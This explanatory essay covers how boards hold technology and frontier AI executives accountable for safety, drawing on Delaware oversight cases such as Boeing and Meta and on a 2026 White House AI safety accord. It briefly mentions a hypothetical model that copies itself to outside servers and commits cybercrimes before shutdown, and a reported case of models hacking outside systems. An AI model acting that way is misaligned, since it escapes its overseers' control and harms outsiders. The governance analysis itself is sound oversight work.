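# How boards of technology companies can hold executives accountable for safety as well as profit

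## Why profit does not measure safety, and what accountability requires

A board of directors oversees a company on behalf of its owners. It appoints the chief executive, sets that person's pay and can dismiss them, and it usually bases those decisions on growth and profit. A board that holds executives accountable for safety also judges them on how well the company prevents, finds and repairs harm from its products and operations, whatever its financial results. Oil companies, aircraft makers and banks faced this problem long before technology companies did. It is now especially pressing at frontier AI companies, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, because a serious failure there could injure large numbers of people who never bought the product.

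### Who answers to whom

Shareholders own the company and elect its directors. The directors choose the chief executive, approve strategy and the largest commitments, and leave daily management to executives. The chief executive often sits on the board and at some companies chairs it. For that reason, investors and stock exchanges want many of the other seats to go to independent directors, who are not employees and have no tie to the company or its managers that could sway their judgement. The law requires directors to watch for serious risks, among other duties, but leaves them wide discretion.

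Jørgensen (2026) points out in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that directors serve part-time, meet periodically and rely on managers to decide what information reaches them. Directors therefore judge executives largely on evidence that the executives have chosen. Financial reporting partly remedies this because outside auditors check the accounts against common rules, and every company reports in the same unit. A director can compare this year's profit with last year's or a rival's, but can't compare safety in the same way because it has no common unit. Jørgensen expects AI tools to narrow the gap by letting directors do their own analysis, though a tool that works only on papers supplied by management will miss whatever those papers omit.

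Corporate governance developed mainly to stop managers from serving themselves instead of the owners. Board elections, independent directors and pay in shares all encourage managers to act in the owners' interests. Safety involves a different conflict, between the owners and everybody else, which these measures can fail to reduce or make worse.

### A launch that pays the owners and costs everyone else

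Suppose a company is about to release a product that will earn it $2 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, nearly all of it to outsiders. The company can lose at most $100 billion, its entire value. Its shareholders have limited liability, so if the company goes bankrupt, they can lose what they invested but don't owe the rest of the damages.

| Outcome | Chance | Result for the owners | Result for everyone, owners included |
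|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 99% | +$2 billion | +$2 billion |
| Disaster | 1% | −$98 billion | −$498 billion |
| Expected result | | +$1 billion | −$3 billion |

The sum leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. That gain would have to exceed $3 billion for the total to be positive.

In this example, the launch is worthwhile for shareholders if the chance of disaster is below 2%, but worthwhile for society as a whole only if it is below 0.4%. Between those two figures, a chief executive who recommends the launch serves the shareholders well at society's expense. This can happen without anyone being dishonest or careless, and a chief executive whose interests were perfectly aligned with the shareholders' would recommend the launch every time.

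The same gap affects spending on safeguards. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, saving the owners an expected $0.5 billion and everyone together an expected $2.5 billion. A company that considered only profit would turn it down.

The mistake would also take a long time to show up in the accounts. A chief executive who made one such launch a year for five years would have a 95% chance of leaving with $10 billion of profit and no disaster. If the risk of each launch were a tenth as large, that chance would be 99.5%. So a board can learn almost nothing from five years without a disaster about which of the two risks it has been running.

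### Where the gap comes from

Bankruptcy limits a company's losses, but even a very rich company's losses are limited in practice if victims cannot show that it caused their injuries, or if the harm surfaces years later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Many of AI's potential harms also fall on third parties. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, that person suffers psychological and social harm for which the developer may never pay.

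How much bankruptcy matters at the largest companies is debatable. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plainly could, but several startups probably could not. Trout, who works for an insurer of AI risks and had earlier treated insolvency as the main problem, concluded that other pressures matter more. That seems right for a $20 billion loss, but it is less reassuring for a $500 billion one, because by the paper's figures those four companies each had net assets in the hundreds of billions.

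The race for market share is the main one among the other pressures. A startup that spends far more than it earns must keep growing or lose its investors, so its managers worry much more from day to day about falling behind a rival than about a rare disaster. Short tenures add to the problem. Trout quotes John Downer, a scholar of catastrophic technologies, who observes that managers hold their posts for a few years and answer to quarterly earnings, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents. A manager who pays for a safeguard bears the cost this year, while the benefit may go to a successor and is only the absence of an accident.

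The evidence that these pressures have reduced safety work at AI companies is only suggestive. Trout cites press reports of developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities or finishing them after release, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. The reports cover only a handful of cases, and the survey measures opinion rather than companies' safety work. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and based its concern on economic theory and findings from other fields. Some of those findings are fairly solid, such as the studies Trout cites that link financial distress with less safe products or more workplace injuries.

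### When safety does pay

However, a company that thinks ahead should often look after safety out of self-interest, because unsafe products drive customers away, injured people sue, and insurers raise their prices. Among AI products, the clearest example is chatbots' tendency to state invented facts with confidence. Businesses hesitate to use an unreliable system for important work, so a developer that fixed this problem would win many customers. Boards don't need a special mechanism to make executives care about fixing it.

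Competition can even increase safety spending. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms. Accidents such as bad advice to a customer cost those firms money, and each firm can reduce its accidents by paying for further safety training. A firm that does so has lower costs, sells more and takes business from its rivals. Because every firm has this motive, they generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profits.

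The supplier is in a weaker position. Its safety work benefits every firm that uses the model, but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates, so it may invest too little in safety. Frontier AI companies are suppliers whenever they sell access to their models. Tsoy also limits the analysis to lower-impact errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, which are the ones at issue in the $500 billion launch.

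Liability can have a similar effect. In economic models that Trout reviews, a company may take more care than is efficient if it is most likely to fail through a ruinous lawsuit, because its owners would lose all its future profits as well as its present assets. In the same models, a company that is most likely to fail through poor sales may take less care than is efficient, and a startup in a race is closer to that position.

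Reputation is the least dependable of these forces, because companies in the same industry share it. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry. Its members set up an unusually effective body to police one another, but only after the accident. Until an industry has such a body, a careless company keeps all the money it saves by neglecting safety, while much of the damage to reputation falls on its competitors.

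Profit is therefore a tolerable guide to safety when harm is frequent, falls on customers who can see it and go elsewhere, and is small enough for the company to pay for in full. It becomes a poor guide as harm becomes rarer, larger, slower to appear and more likely to fall on outsiders. A chatbot giving a customer faulty advice is an example of the first kind of harm. Trout imagines an example of the second, in which a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. No customer was involved, and the board could not have predicted the harm from earlier sales figures.

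### The four parts of accountability

A board needs another way to hold executives accountable for harms of the second kind. Any way of doing this has four parts, which the $2 billion launch can illustrate.

- A standard, written before the decision, of what counts as safe enough. The board might forbid any launch with more than a 0.4% chance of disaster, the point at which everyone together breaks even. Estimates of rare risks are seldom that precise, so a workable standard would also name the tests a product must pass and the safeguards it must have.
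- Information about whether the company has met the standard, which reaches the board without the executives who want the launch being able to trim it.
- A judgement by someone independent, who does not gain from the launch and does not owe their position to the person proposing it.
- A consequence that follows from the judgement. The board may hold back the launch, cut an executive's pay or, at the extreme, dismiss the chief executive.

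Accountability requires a standard, independent information and a willingness to act, and these depend on each other. If the board has no standard, executives can argue after any accident that the risk had looked reasonable at the time. If it has a standard but no information of its own, it must rely on executives to assess themselves. If it can judge their performance but never acts on its judgement, managers soon learn which of its wishes they can ignore.

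Several common arrangements look like accountability but lack one or more of these parts. An advisory council of outside experts may be well informed and independent, but executives can reject its advice without consequence. Disclosure gives the public information but does not determine who will judge it or what will happen afterward. It can support accountability because investors, journalists and regulators may act on what they read, though they are not required to.

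Being responsible for safety is different from being accountable for it. A head of safety is responsible for running tests and fixing faults but, however conscientious, is accountable only when someone else can examine the work and act on the result. Appointing a head of safety can also leave the chief executive unaccountable, if the head of safety takes the blame for a launch that the chief executive insisted on.

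In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, Nora Denzel, the lead independent director of the chipmaker AMD, calls hollow governance "vibe governance". The company has a policy, a framework, staff training and a new software tool, but nobody has settled who is responsible for the outcome or what evidence shows that the controls work.

### How far boards oversee AI

Surveys suggest that many boards discuss AI without setting the metrics they need to hold executives accountable, at least at large companies that use AI. Few of the respondents can have come from the handful of companies that build the most capable systems. In the *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), more than 62% of directors said that their full board set aside time to discuss AI. Formal arrangements were much rarer. According to a table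 in NACD's *Governance Surveys*, with 146 respondents, 27% of boards had written AI oversight into a committee's charter, and about 6% had set metrics for management's reports.

A larger and more recent survey, which IBM commissioned in September 2026, covered 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in Europe and the Gulf. Four in five said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the previous year (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*). Only 40% of those organisations had changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. This does not prove neglect, because the executives reported the figures themselves and some incidents may not have called for a change.

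*AI 사고는 이사회까지 갔는데⋯거버넌스 바꾼 기업은 40%* (최, 2026) also reports that 98% of the executives in the same survey said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But they disagreed about who should answer for harm done by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. The most common answer was the chief information or technology officer, at 17%.

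## Establishing what the law requires and allows directors to do

A board that wants to hold back a profitable product needs to know whether shareholders can sue it for giving up the profit, and what they can sue it for neglecting. In the United States, both answers depend on the state where the company is incorporated. For most large companies, including Boeing, Anthropic and OpenAI, that state is Delaware, whose Court of Chancery specialises in disputes about directors' duties. Delaware law gives directors wide freedom to put safety ahead of profit, and penalises them for neglecting safety only in extreme cases.

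### Giving up profit for safety

When shareholders challenge a business decision, a Delaware judge starts by presuming that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Lawyers call this presumption the business judgement rule. Shareholders can overcome it by showing, for example, that the directors stood to gain personally or were grossly careless. Otherwise the judge does not ask whether the decision was wise. A board can therefore delay a launch for six months of further testing without much fear of a lawsuit, even if the company loses the market to a rival.

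The rule leaves open whether serving the company means making as much money as possible for shareholders. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919), Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends and had spoken of employing more people and selling cheaper cars. The Michigan Supreme Court held that a business exists primarily for its shareholders' profit and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to stop Ford's expansion plans, reasoning that judges are not business experts. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the two men who controlled the classified-advertising site Craigslist had adopted a defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, to preserve the site's community-minded culture. The Court of Chancery struck down the defence, reasoning that directors of an ordinary for-profit company cannot openly adopt a policy of not maximising its value for shareholders.

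Scholars disagree about how much these cases matter. Lynn Stout argued in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012) that directors have no enforceable duty to maximise profit, since they can defend almost any generous act as good for the company in the long run. Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, rejected that view in *The Dangers of Denial* (2015), arguing that directors must make shareholders' welfare their goal and may look after other people only as a means to it.

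The two views rarely lead to different results on safety. The $2 billion launch was a good bet for the owners, but a board could refuse it because the 1% chance of disaster is only a guess, or because a disaster would wipe out the owners' entire investment. A court would almost certainly accept either reason. The board would face legal difficulty only if it said the launch was good for shareholders and then refused it anyway for the public's sake.

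Shareholders have also failed to convince courts that directors must consider harm to outsiders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder pointed out that most investors own shares in many companies, so they lose money on their other holdings when Meta harms the wider economy. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit because directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that one company.

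### The balancing rule for public benefit corporations

A company can avoid much of this argument by becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company have this form. Delaware's statute requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose. The directors could therefore refuse the $2 billion launch and openly give the public's interest as their reason.

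The directors could also approve it. The statute does not specify how to weigh the three interests, and a judge will uphold how the directors balanced them if they were informed, had no personal conflict and reached a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. OpenAI's charter is stricter for safety and security decisions, where directors may consider only the company's mission.

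The balancing rule protects a cautious board much better than it restrains a reckless one, because only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and they need at least 2% of the shares between them. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, 2% comes to $10 billion. The holders of such stakes are mainly founders, large investors and business partners, who are unlikely to sue a company for putting profit first. Customers, neighbours and victims cannot enforce the rule, though someone injured by the product may have an ordinary claim for damages.

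### How the duty of oversight developed

Directors owe their company a duty of oversight, whatever its legal form. They must try in good faith to keep a working system for reporting serious risks, and to act on the warnings they receive through it. Judges developed this duty case by case, beginning with a shareholder lawsuit against the directors of Caremark International, a healthcare company. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud over payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. The directors had not ordered the payments to doctors.

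Chancellor William Allen wrote in 1996, when he approved a settlement in the Caremark case, that directors could be liable for failing to set up a system for reporting problems to them. Lawyers still call these suits Caremark claims. But Allen wrote that only a sustained or systematic failure would show bad faith, and *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes his remark that the claim was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

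The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank, AmSouth, which had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The shareholders lost because AmSouth's board had a reasonable reporting system, even though it had not caught the problem. The court held that directors can breach the duty in either of two ways:

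- They utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls.
- They set up a system but consciously fail to monitor it, so that they do not learn of problems that need their attention. Ignoring a clear warning, or "red flag", belongs here too.

The court also classed the breach as disloyalty. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies' charters do so, but a charter cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith. Shareholders who want damages for poor oversight must therefore show that directors knew they were failing in their duty, and even gross negligence is not enough. Directors rarely put such knowledge in writing, so shareholders must usually ask a judge to infer it from what the board did and did not do.

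*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made that inference easier. Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker, had an outbreak of listeria, a food-borne bacterium, that killed three people. It recalled every product, closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received alarming inspection results for years, but the board's minutes contained no sign that directors had heard of them.

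Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) explains that the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived the suit after the Court of Chancery dismissed it. Blue Bell argued that it followed food regulations and that managers briefed directors on operations, but the judges replied that this was management's work, not the board's. Because Blue Bell sold only ice cream, food safety was "mission critical", and a board that made no effort to stay informed about it could be acting in bad faith.

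These cases concerned directors, but in January 2023 the Court of Chancery ruled that executives also owe a duty of oversight, in a suit over sexual harassment at McDonald's. David Fairhurst, the global head of human resources, had allegedly ignored signs of widespread harassment and harassed employees himself. Executives' duty generally covers only their own area, but it includes reporting serious warnings to the chief executive or the board. The suit soon failed, after the court found that the directors had responded to the problem in good faith.

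The ruling gives a board a legal claim against a safety executive who knowingly suppresses a warning. Shareholders find it harder to use, because a claim for harm to the company belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to sue. To bring the claim on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, shareholders must first ask the board to act or show that asking would be futile, for instance because at least half the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. Most oversight suits end at this stage, before shareholders can question a witness. Some survive, and Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) describes one, over the failed drug maker Teligent, that did so in September 2025.

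### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The best-known oversight suit about product safety followed two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) recounts that the position of the aircraft's engines tended to push its nose up, so Boeing added software to push it down. The software could act on a single sensor's reading. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a false reading made the software force the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

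According to the shareholders' complaint, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes. Its audit committee dealt with risk but concentrated on finance and legal compliance. Directors did not discuss safety regularly, and nobody had to report to them about it. When the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, sent them information, he chose what to include. Employees' complaints about safety and the pace of production did not reach the board.

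The board also reacted slowly to the first crash. It held its first call about Lion Air more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 the directors decided to delay an internal investigation until the regulators had finished theirs. The aircraft kept flying, and the second crash came the next month. David Calhoun, then the lead director, later told newspapers that the board had responded quickly and thoroughly, but its records contradicted him.

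In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the claim against the directors to proceed on both grounds from *Stone v. Ritter*. The board had no reporting system for aircraft safety before the Lion Air crash, much as Blue Bell's board had none for food safety, and it then disregarded the crash as a red flag. Zurn relied partly on the directors' own words, including emails proposing safety reviews that they had never held, to infer that they knew they were falling short. She dismissed the claims against the executives because the shareholders had not shown that asking the board to bring those claims would be futile.

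Zurn had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and they never went to trial. At the settlement hearing, the shareholders' own lawyer, Joel Friedlander, said it would have been very difficult to prove that bad faith before the Lion Air crash had caused it (transcript, *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Delaware Court of Chancery, 2022). The claim about the months between the two crashes was stronger, but it covered only part of Boeing's losses of more than $20 billion.

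The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, then the largest recovery from an oversight claim in Delaware. Boeing also agreed to a set of reforms:

- The board would add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety and keep at least three such directors.
- Only independent directors would sit on its aerospace safety committee, which the board had created after the crashes. Executives would have to report specified matters to it, including employees' safety complaints and important exchanges with the regulator.
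- The chief aerospace safety officer would report to the full board at least twice a year.
- A neutral ombudsperson would hear confidential concerns from employees who carry out certification work for the regulator.
- Different people would serve as chair and chief executive.
- The board would keep considering safety measures when it set top executives' pay, and Boeing would publish its safety improvements.

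The ombudsperson programme had to last five years and the other measures at least four, so Boeing could drop most of them from 2026.

The directors paid nothing themselves and admitted no fault. Walter Ryan, who held about $6 million of Boeing shares, objected that even a small personal payment would have deterred other boards. His lawyer suggested $1 million from Muilenburg, who had left with $62 million. The lawyer put Boeing's losses at $23 billion, and the insurance payment covered about 1% of that. Zurn called the wish for contrition understandable but approved the deal because no court had found the directors liable and a victory at trial would have brought no reforms. The case therefore affected the directors mainly through public exposure and changes to how they worked.

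### Privacy, hacking and AI

The only oversight claim against a public company's directors known to have reached trial concerned Facebook, now Meta. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their permission. Facebook had promised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2012 not to share users' data without consent, and in 2019 the FTC fined it $5 billion for breaking that promise. Shareholders accused Mark Zuckerberg and other directors of letting the violations continue, and alleged that the board had overpaid the FTC so that the agency would spare Zuckerberg personally (Insurance Journal, 2025).

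The trial opened on 16 July 2025, and the parties settled after one day of testimony. They kept the sum secret until a court filing in November showed it was $190 million. The shareholders had sought at least $7 billion, though Yehonatan Shiman on the CLS Blue Sky Blog puts the claim at $8 billion. The money comes from insurers and goes to Meta, not to individual investors, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors' Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025). Meta also agreed to strengthen its privacy oversight and whistleblower protections (Outlook Business, *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement*).

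The court approved the deal in April 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026), the deal spared Zuckerberg from testifying. It also meant the court did not rule on what a technology company's board must do to oversee the company's products.

The shareholders got as far as they did partly because the 2012 agreement was legally binding. Delaware judges distinguish sharply between overseeing compliance with the law and overseeing business risk. Directors may not decide to break the law, but they may judge how much other risk to run. Two cybersecurity suits failed largely for this reason. Shareholders sued Marriott's directors after hackers stole guests' records from a hotel chain the company had bought, and lost in 2021. Shareholders also sued the directors of SolarWinds after hackers hid malicious code in an update that thousands of its customers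 installed. The board had allegedly gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity, yet the Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2022 and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed. No law specified how much SolarWinds had to spend on keeping hackers out, and the judge saw poor oversight but not bad faith.

AI safety would often fall on the same side of the line. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) found in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* warns that a patchwork of controls run by operating staff would not satisfy the oversight duty, and that boards need a view of AI risk across the whole company. It also notes that existing rules give directors a baseline to meet in other areas, such as auditing. Regulation of AI is too fragmented to do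 the same.

Shareholders' AI-related suits have so far relied on existing copyright law. In a suit filed on 30 June 2026, a shareholder alleged that Microsoft's directors had knowingly allowed the company to infringe copyright while developing its AI products (The D&O Diary, 2026). The D&O Diary (2026) had reported a similar suit against Adobe's board in April. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington state, so its case may be a poor guide to Delaware law. Neither suit concerns physical injury or dangerous capabilities. A shareholder who sued over those would first have to identify a law that the company had broken or a disaster it was plainly heading for.

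### Getting the company's records

Shareholders need detailed evidence before a court will let them question anyone, and they get most of it from the company's own files. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets them inspect records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that in August 2025, in a second suit against Boeing's directors, Vice Chancellor Zurn required the shareholders to write their complaint from Section 220 records alone, without documents from parallel litigation.

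Delaware had narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records that March. Shareholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. They can normally obtain only a fixed list of formal documents, such as charters, minutes, papers given to the board or its committees, and directors' statements about their independence. To get anything else, including emails, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential. The main exception is that if a company lacks basic records such as minutes, a court can order it to hand over the nearest equivalent.

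The Delaware Supreme Court upheld other parts of the same 2025 act in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy* (2026). That challenge concerned deals with controlling shareholders, so the court did not rule on the act's limits on access to records. It is still unclear how readily judges will find a "compelling need".

The change affects some claims more than others. A suit like the one against Blue Bell depends on minutes that never mention safety, and shareholders can still get those. A suit alleging that directors knowingly ignored a warning often depends on their informal messages to one another, as it did at Boeing, and those are now much harder to obtain. A board also has more control over the documents shareholders will see, because it approves its own minutes.

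### Paperwork and the public

Critics can fairly object that such a duty rewards boards for keeping good records, whether or not their products are safe. The second Boeing suit is the best evidence for this objection. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, and eight people suffered minor injuries. Boeing's workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put the bolts back. They made no record of the removal, and nobody inspected the work.

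By then Boeing had carried out its reforms. The safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. Shareholders searched the resulting reports and filled 95 pages of their complaint with warnings about inexperienced workers, defective parts from suppliers and poor record-keeping. Zurn (2026) dismissed the suit, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, and accepted the defence's argument that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Most of the warnings described general business risks, problems managers were already working on, or matters unconnected with the door plug.

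One of those problems was "stamping", in which employees wrongly certified that they had completed a manufacturing step or inspection. Reports to the board showed no improvement between 2021 and 2023, despite new training and repeated analysis of the causes. Zurn concluded that managers were attending to an ongoing risk and that the reports did not require the board to act. A safety engineer might well conclude instead that the remedy was failing and that the board should demand another. But the legal test is whether directors tried in good faith, and they can meet it even if the problem does not improve.

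Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, recommend that boards keep detailed records of what they heard and how they followed up. They represented Boeing in the case, but other firms give much the same advice. *Duty of Oversight* adds that good records may persuade shareholders' lawyers not to sue.

Even so, the reforms changed how the directors acted as well as what they documented. After the Lion Air crash, the directors took more than three weeks to hold an optional call. After the door plug blew out, the safety committee met within a day and twice more in the following week, and it arranged for members to visit the factory, which they did on 18 January. Before the accident, the board had also agreed to slow production for the sake of quality, according to Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery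 Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*. The reforms did not prevent the missing bolts, but they do suggest that the threat of liability can get safety information to directors, even if it cannot make them use it well.

A stricter duty would have its own drawbacks. When Vice Chancellor Lori Will dismissed a suit against the directors of the pharmacy chain Walgreens in 2024, she warned that stretching oversight claims would weaken the business judgement rule and drain money from the companies that shareholders claim to help, Hogan Lovells reports. Weakening the rule matters for safety because, if judges began to second-guess how much risk a board accepts, shareholders could also sue a board for being too cautious.

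The other half of the objection, that the duty protects the company's value and not the public, is largely true. Directors owe the duty to the company, shareholders enforce it, and the company receives any money recovered. The families of the people who died on the two flights received none of the $237.5 million and had to rely on their own claims and on Boeing's agreements with prosecutors. Harm to outsiders counts only if it involves breaking the law or threatens to hurt the company too.

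Directors may not have the company break the law for profit, even when the fines would cost less than compliance, and this rule gives the public some protection. The leading example is Massey Energy, a coal company where a mine explosion killed 29 workers in 2010. The Court of Chancery found it plausible that Massey's directors and managers had knowingly broken mine-safety law to cut costs, which would have been disloyal to the company. Directors of AI companies have the same duty to obey safety laws, so each new legal requirement gives shareholders something they can enforce.

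Where no such law exists, a board can write its own safety standard, and the business judgement rule will protect the directors if the standard costs the company money. The board can also require executives to tell it when a model fails a safety test. After the McDonald's ruling, an executive who knowingly hid such a failure would risk being sued by the company as well as losing their job.

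## Setting up a board safety committee

A safety rule is of little use unless some directors have the time and skill to check that executives follow it. A board of ten or so part-time members cannot examine test results in depth, so it needs a smaller group to do that and report back. Boards already oversee the accounts this way through an audit committee, and a safety committee does the same for harm from the company's products and operations.

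American stock exchanges require listed companies to have an audit committee, and the Federal Reserve requires large banks to have a risk committee. No similar rule requires technology companies to have a safety committee. The nearest thing to a common standard is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official name for AI.) President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, and the president of OpenAI.

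### The White House accord

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits that each company agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
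2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this work. It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it must ensure that problems get fixed.

The layers overlap because the people who run a control may not notice that it has failed, or may not want to report it. Banks call a similar arrangement the three lines of defence. The board committee matters most when executives already know about a problem and have decided to accept it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Months later, the company's models began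 hacking outside systems. Under the accord, such warnings should reach directors too.

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By then, SpaceX had replaced xAI as one of the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| What each company should have done | By |
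|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engaged an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Published a plan and timetable for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopted minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Held a first compliance review by independent directors (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for setting standards for the controls they will assess. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the committees could hold their January meetings without any audit findings to discuss. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House describing even the meeting as only an aim. By February, a company could have met every deadline without an outsider completing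 a test of its controls.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody has announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called it a start. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he did not name any members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

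The accord may still affect directors' legal position. Ignoring it would not break the law, so shareholders would struggle to base an oversight claim on that alone. But a committee that gets regular reports from auditors will also get their warnings, and directors who consciously ignore a serious warning can be liable.

The accord's description of the fourth layer leaves most of the committee's design to each company. The committee must ensure that problems get fixed, but the accord does not specify how many directors should sit on it, what they should know or whether they can block a release.

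### What existing committees cover

According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the accord requires each company to designate an independent board committee. A company could therefore choose one it already has, but few existing committees concentrate on safety.

| Company | Nearest equivalent to a safety committee | Remit | Signed the accord? |
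|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Risk and Compliance Committee | Legal, policy, reputational and operational risks; obeying the law | Yes, through Google |
| Meta | Risk & Strategy Committee, with the Audit & Privacy Committee | Risk and strategy; accounts, privacy and product compliance | Yes |
| Microsoft (2024) | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Responsible AI, alongside sustainability and other policy matters | No |
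| Nvidia (2025) | No dedicated committee, only audit, compensation, and nominating and governance | Divided among the three and the full board | Yes |
| Boeing | Aerospace Safety Committee | Safe design, manufacture, operation and maintenance of aerospace products | Not an AI developer |

Only Boeing has a board committee devoted solely to product safety. Among AI companies, OpenAI comes closest, with a safety and security committee that can delay a release. SpaceX's board oversees rockets and satellites as well as AI models, and a single safety committee for all three would need an unusual range of knowledge.

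Alphabet agreed to create its committee in 2025 to settle an antitrust dispute. Shareholders had sued its directors over the company's conduct towards competitors, and the settlement also committed Alphabet to spending $500 million over ten years on compliance. Alphabet (2026) told shareholders that the committee would give specialised attention to regulatory and operational risks. The statement of purpose in Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* charter does not mention AI. Operational risk is a broad category that would include both a model escaping its developers' control and a power cut at a data centre.

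*AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024), a shareholder proposal, had called on Alphabet to write AI oversight explicitly into a committee's charter. Its supporters could not tell how directors resolved conflicts between the company's AI principles and its financial goals, and a general reference to operational risk would not have made this clear.

Meta's committee charters used to be more specific about safety than they are now. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal in 2018, its audit committee began reviewing each year the main ways people could use the company's services to cause harm or undermine public safety. The *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) then gave another committee principal responsibility for helping the board oversee AI development and young users' well-being. Meta reorganised its committees in June 2025, and the *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee*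 (2025) has the directors who check the accounts oversee product compliance too. The *Charter of the Risk & Strategy Committee* (2025) describes that committee's purpose only as helping the board oversee risk and strategy.

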